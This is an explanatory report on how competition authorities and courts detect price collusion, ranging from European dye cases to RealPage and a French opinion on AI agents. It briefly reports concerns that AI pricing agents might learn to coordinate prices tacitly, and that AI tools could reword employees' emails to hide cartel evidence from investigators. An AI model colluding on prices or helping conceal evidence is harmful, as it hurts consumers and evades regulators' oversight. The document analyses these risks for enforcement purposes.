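| Structural breaks | Mexico's authority cited a fall in drug prices after a new rival entered, but formal break tests appear mainly in academic studies |
| Response delays | Germany's 2011 fuel inquiry, which did not accuse anyone of a breach |
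| Granger tests | None in the OECD's review |

Since authorities hide their methods, some may use Granger tests without saying so. Economists have also proposed these tests for deciding which products compete, a question that arises in merger cases. In those cases, a link between two sellers' prices is a sign that they are rivals.

A screen can be enough to justify a search. In Brazil, officials noticed that two bidders for fire-protection contracts had given the same email address. The competition authority then screened the tenders in which those firms and their competitors had bid, and a judge authorised raids on 14 companies based on the results. Brazilian judges usually allow such raids only after a cartel member has confessed in return for leniency.

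A screen is rarely enough to prove a case by itself. The OECD's main example is from Mexico, where drug companies submitted identical winning bids, took turns winning, and ended up with similar market shares. The Supreme Court upheld the decision against them in 2015 and accepted economic analysis as proof. Even there, the authority also had evidence that the companies' staff knew each other, travelled together and communicated.

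False alarms make it harder to decide what to investigate. South Korea's screening system gave so many tenders a high score that officials struggled to choose among them. A screen that works in one market can also fail in another. The OECD describes classifiers that correctly sorted 88 to 93 percent of Japanese construction tenders after researchers trained them on similar Japanese data. Accuracy fell when researchers trained them on Swiss tenders and tested them on Japanese ones, or the reverse, partly because competitive Japanese bids were about as tightly bunched as rigged Swiss bids. An auditor should expect the same difficulty when applying a threshold learned from petrol stations to language-model agents.

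If an authority relies on a statistical model in its final decision, it may have to show the model to the accused companies. The European Commission lost a merger case against the parcel company UPS because it had used a different model from the one it had disclosed. The EU's highest court held that UPS needed to show only a slight chance that it could have defended itself better. An authority that tries several lag lengths or sampling intervals should therefore expect the defence to ask about all of them.

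### Simultaneous price increases in European law

EU law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In *Dyestuffs* (1972), the European Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without reaching an agreement.

About ten producers supplied 80 percent of the dyes sold in the common market. They raised their prices in 1964, 1965 and 1967, each time by the same percentage within a country, on nearly the same products and within a short period. The Commission fined them, relying on these increases and on similarly worded instructions that several producers had sent to their subsidiaries at almost the same time.

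These instructions are better timing evidence than public announcements because they show that each firm had decided by the time it sent them. If two head offices order the same price increase on the same evening, before either has published anything, neither can be reacting to the other's public price. A shared cost increase could still explain the timing but is less likely to explain the wording of the instructions.

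The Court held that parallel conduct is not itself a concerted practice but can be strong evidence of one if it leads to conditions that do not match normal competition. Prices and market structures differed between countries, so the Court found it hard to believe that the producers had independently chosen the same increases on the same dates. In 1965 and 1967 they had announced the increases in advance, which let them see one another's reactions before the new prices took effect. When the Italian producer ACNA did not join the 1965 increase, the others dropped theirs in Italy.

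ACNA's refusal, like BP's skipped Wednesdays in Perth, shows that the other firms' prices depended on what one rival did. But a competitive firm would also abandon an increase if a rival's lower price threatened to take its customers. The advance announcements and the instructions were therefore more useful to the Commission than the abandoned increase in Italy.

The same kind of evidence failed in *Wood Pulp* (1993). The Commission had found that about 40 producers coordinated the prices they announced each quarter to European paper makers. The announcements were often only days apart. The Court commissioned its own expert reports and ruled that parallel conduct proves coordination only if coordination is "the only plausible explanation".

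The experts found an explanation other than coordination for the dates of the pulp producers' price announcements. Paper makers wanted to know prices in advance because pulp made up most of their costs. They bought from several producers and told each one what the others were charging. Some sales agents also worked for more than one producer, and the trade press reported new prices quickly. News of the first announcement could therefore reach the other producers within days, which was fast enough to explain the dates. The Court annulled the finding that the producers had coordinated their announced prices.

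Pricing software makes it easier for a seller to argue that it was only responding to a rival's price. A program that checks rivals' prices every five minutes can match an increase almost immediately without any contact between the owners. A short delay between price changes is therefore weaker evidence of coordination in faster markets. An authority would need evidence that a seller acted before it could have seen its rival's price, such as a log of when its program checked prices.

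### One message to thirty travel agencies

In *Eturas* (2016), the common signal was a message sent through the internal messaging of Eturas, an online booking system that Lithuanian travel agencies shared. In August 2009 the system's administrator told the agencies that it would limit online discounts to 3 percent, and the system then applied the limit. An agency could still offer a larger discount but had to take extra technical steps. Lithuania's competition authority fined Eturas and 30 agencies.

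The issue in this case was which agencies had known about the platform's new discount limit and gone along with it. Timing evidence could not settle this, because the limit fully explained why the discounts fell at the same moment. The Court of Justice held that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency knew its contents. A national court could presume knowledge if other evidence supported it, but it had to give the agency a chance to show that it had not received the message or had read it only later.

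An agency that knew of the plan could avoid liability by objecting publicly, reporting it to the authorities or regularly offering discounts above the limit. Goodwin's *Algorithmic Pricing and AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* (2026), a law firm's review of recent cases, points out that it is unclear how this approach applies to programs that learn to keep prices high without any person knowing. People who never received a message had no opportunity to object to it.

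For agents on a shared platform, the most useful timestamp may be when each agent opened a message, rather than when it next acted.

### Parallel conduct in American courts

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits only conduct that involves an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers sued regional phone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court held that the case could not proceed on parallel conduct alone, because each company might have had its own reasons not to expand. The complaint also had to contain facts that made an agreement plausible.

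The Court said that parallel conduct does not support a claim if it results from chance, independent responses to a common stimulus, or interdependence without an advance understanding. The last of these covers tacit collusion, so even perfect evidence of tacit collusion would not establish a breach of Section 1. But the Court gave an example of parallel conduct that might suffice: "complex and historically unprecedented changes in pricing structure made at the very same time" by several competitors for no other discernible reason.

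*Twombly* matters to auditors because it applies before plaintiffs can demand documents from the companies. A plaintiff who has only public prices may need the sellers' internal logs to rule out a common signal, but can't get those logs until a judge finds the complaint plausible without them.

In cases about shared software, the program's design can fill this gap, although using the same program as a competitor is not enough. According to Goodwin, US courts have been much less receptive to claims at this stage when the tool gives recommendations that users can override and does not mix competitors' confidential data.

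### Airline fares that nobody could buy

In December 1992 the US Department of Justice sued eight airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which collected their fares and sent them to travel agents' computers. The department alleged that the airlines had used the system to negotiate prices.

Each fare could carry a first ticket date, before which nobody could buy it. Suppose that on 1 March an airline files a $20 increase with a first ticket date of 15 March. The airline loses no customers to the increase during those two weeks. If its rivals file the same increase, the airline lets its own take effect, and if they don't, it can postpone or withdraw it. The department alleged that the airlines also used codes attached to fares to link one route to another, so that an airline could threaten to cut fares on a rival's important route unless the rival dropped a discount elsewhere.

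The evidence of bargaining was in the fare filings that the airlines revised and withdrew, just as the evidence of negotiation in Melbourne's petrol prices was in the delays. A record of the prices passengers paid would show only the increases that took effect. The pulp producers' announcements helped customers plan, but many of the airlines' filings were for fares that no traveller ever had the chance to buy.

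The airlines denied wrongdoing and settled, two at the start and the other six in 1994. The settlements restricted advance announcements of fare increases and have since expired. No court decided whether the airlines had colluded.

### Amazon's forecasts of who would follow

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in 2023, and part of its case concerns an algorithm called Project Nessie internally. Marianas Variety's *US judge sets October 2026 trial for FTC antitrust suit against Amazon* reports the FTC's claim that Nessie identified products for which Amazon predicted other online stores would follow its price increases. The FTC alleges that Amazon used Nessie to take more than a billion dollars from American households. Amazon argued that the FTC had confused "common retail practices" with anticompetitive conduct and had identified no harm to consumers.

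If the allegation is right, Amazon was doing its own lead-lag analysis. Suppose, for illustration, that a store sells 100 units of a product at a profit of $2 each. If it raises the price by $1 and rivals follow, it sells 95 units and earns $285 instead of $200. If they don't follow, it sells 50 and earns $150. The increase raises expected profit only if the chance that rivals follow is above 37 percent. The store could use past response rates to identify which products clear that threshold.

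The FTC's case is about Amazon's own conduct, and it does not allege that the other stores agreed to follow. A reliable pattern of following could therefore help the FTC without any evidence of communication. But the pattern would show only that Amazon's forecasts were accurate, and the court would still have to decide whether acting on them was unlawful.

Law360 reports that a federal judge found nothing "unconscionable" about the project and nothing deceptive about how Amazon concealed it. The antitrust claims over Amazon's pricing are still open, and MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* gives 29 March 2027 as the trial date.

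### RealPage and year-old data

The Department of Justice sued the rent-software company RealPage in August 2024, alleging that it used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to their competitors. They settled in November 2025 without a trial or any admission, and a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

A US Department of Justice (2025) court filing on the RealPage settlement distinguishes runtime operation, when the software recommends a rent for a particular apartment, from model training, when RealPage builds the models that predict supply and demand. The US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) bars RealPage from using competitors' nonpublic data at runtime, with limited exceptions. RealPage may train models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come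 from an active lease.

Suppose a landlord privately grants a tenant a discount in March 2026 on a two-year lease. RealPage could not use that lease at runtime to advise the building across the street. It also could not normally train a model on the lease until it ended in 2028, although leases in a database copy at least 16 months old no longer count as active.

The delay matters because a landlord has already gained from a discount if competitors learn of it only a year or more later. But the restriction covers only nonpublic data, so the software can still react at once to advertised rents, discounts and vacancies. An auditor who found that one landlord's recommended rents quickly followed another's would have to check whether the information could have come from public listings. A fast response to a secret discount would be much stronger evidence of a breach.

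Other terms address the software's role as a common signal. When a building has too little data of its own, RealPage can use a "synthetic curve", an estimate of supply or demand made without lease data or other nonpublic data. It may not use the same curve for different owners' buildings in the same metropolitan area. If the software limits how far a recommended rent can move from the previous day's, the limits must be the same for increases and cuts. RealPage also can't reward landlords for accepting its recommendations.

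The settlement ended only the federal government's case. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* describes a group of states asking the court to let their claims continue. Renters had also sued RealPage and many landlords. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official website for the renters' settlements, puts the fund at $359,925,000 and notes that the defendants deny wrongdoing and that the court has not decided who is right. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court has since approved the settlements. Neither the payments nor the new restrictions amount to a finding that the landlords colluded.

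### New laws that change what has to be proved

California, one of two American states that changed their laws in October 2025, now prohibits using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing others to adopt the prices the algorithm recommends. The law makes it easier to start a case under the state's main antitrust statute, because a complaint must make a conspiracy plausible but does not need to include facts that tend to exclude independent action. A plaintiff with suggestive timing evidence may therefore get access to the companies' records sooner, but still has to prove the conspiracy.

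New York's law bars residential landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that combines data from several owners and uses an algorithm to recommend rents. The main evidence in such a case would be how the software works and whether the landlord used it. A landlord could break the law even if its rents never moved in step with other landlords' rents.

Germany has gone further by letting its competition authority impose remedies without finding a violation. Section 32f(3) of the German Competition Act, introduced in 2023, allows this after a sector inquiry if the authority determines that competition in the sector suffers from a significant and continuing malfunction. The authority should use this power only when its ordinary ones are not enough.

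In March 2025 the Bundeskartellamt (2025) opened a proceeding into wholesale fuel, its first of this kind. It is examining price information services, particularly those of Argus Media and S&P Global, because very detailed market data could help sellers tacitly settle on a higher price. Its earlier inquiry had found no indications of specific violations.

Timing evidence is better suited to the power in section 32f(3) than to cartel law. The 2011 fuel inquiry could show that Shell and Aral followed each other after exactly three hours, but not that they had agreed to. Under section 32f(3), the authority would not need to prove an agreement, though it would still have to show that the pattern reflected a lasting failure of competition.

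Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has instead focused on the exchange of information. According to Goodwin, the CMA began investigating in February 2026 whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared sensitive information through a hotel data tool. An authority can base such a case on what data the companies exchanged, without testing whose prices moved first.

Goodwin also warns about AI tools that scan employees' draft emails and suggest safer wording for anything that might become evidence of a cartel. Emails exposed the British poster sellers and have been central to most major cartel cases of the past two decades. If companies use such tools to hide collusion, authorities will have to rely more on economic evidence. The record of who used the tool, and when, may also become evidence.

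### The French opinion on AI agents

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, published its opinion on AI agents, *Avis n° 26-A-05*, on 17 July 2026. The opinion covers the whole sector and does not judge whether any company broke the law. Its passage on collusion is short and mostly reports concerns that companies raised in a public consultation.

Those companies thought that agents could collude only if their role expanded, so that sellers' agents set prices and chose which products to promote, while buyers' agents negotiated prices and recommended products. Tacit coordination would then be possible on the sellers' side if there were only a few different agents. The authority also cites the CMA's view that advanced systems told to maximise profit might learn to coordinate without any company intending it.

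The authority concluded that agents were still too limited for algorithmic cartels. The agents could not yet negotiate or truly represent a buyer on their own, and services that completed purchases for users were not available in France. This conclusion applies to shopping agents in mid-2026, not to pricing software, which sellers already use widely. The authority's English summary, *AI agents*, says the risk could materialise if agents began to take part in price negotiations.

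One of the conditions may be closer to being met than the others. The opinion puts the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84 percent of the world market for AI agents in May 2026. If shops let agents from these companies set their prices, many competitors would be using the same model. Their prices could then match from the start, as the Gemini sellers' opening prices did in Lee's simulations, with no lag for an auditor to measure. The authority recommends enforcing existing rules, making services work together and keeping technical standards open, but it does not propose a test for detecting collusion between agents.
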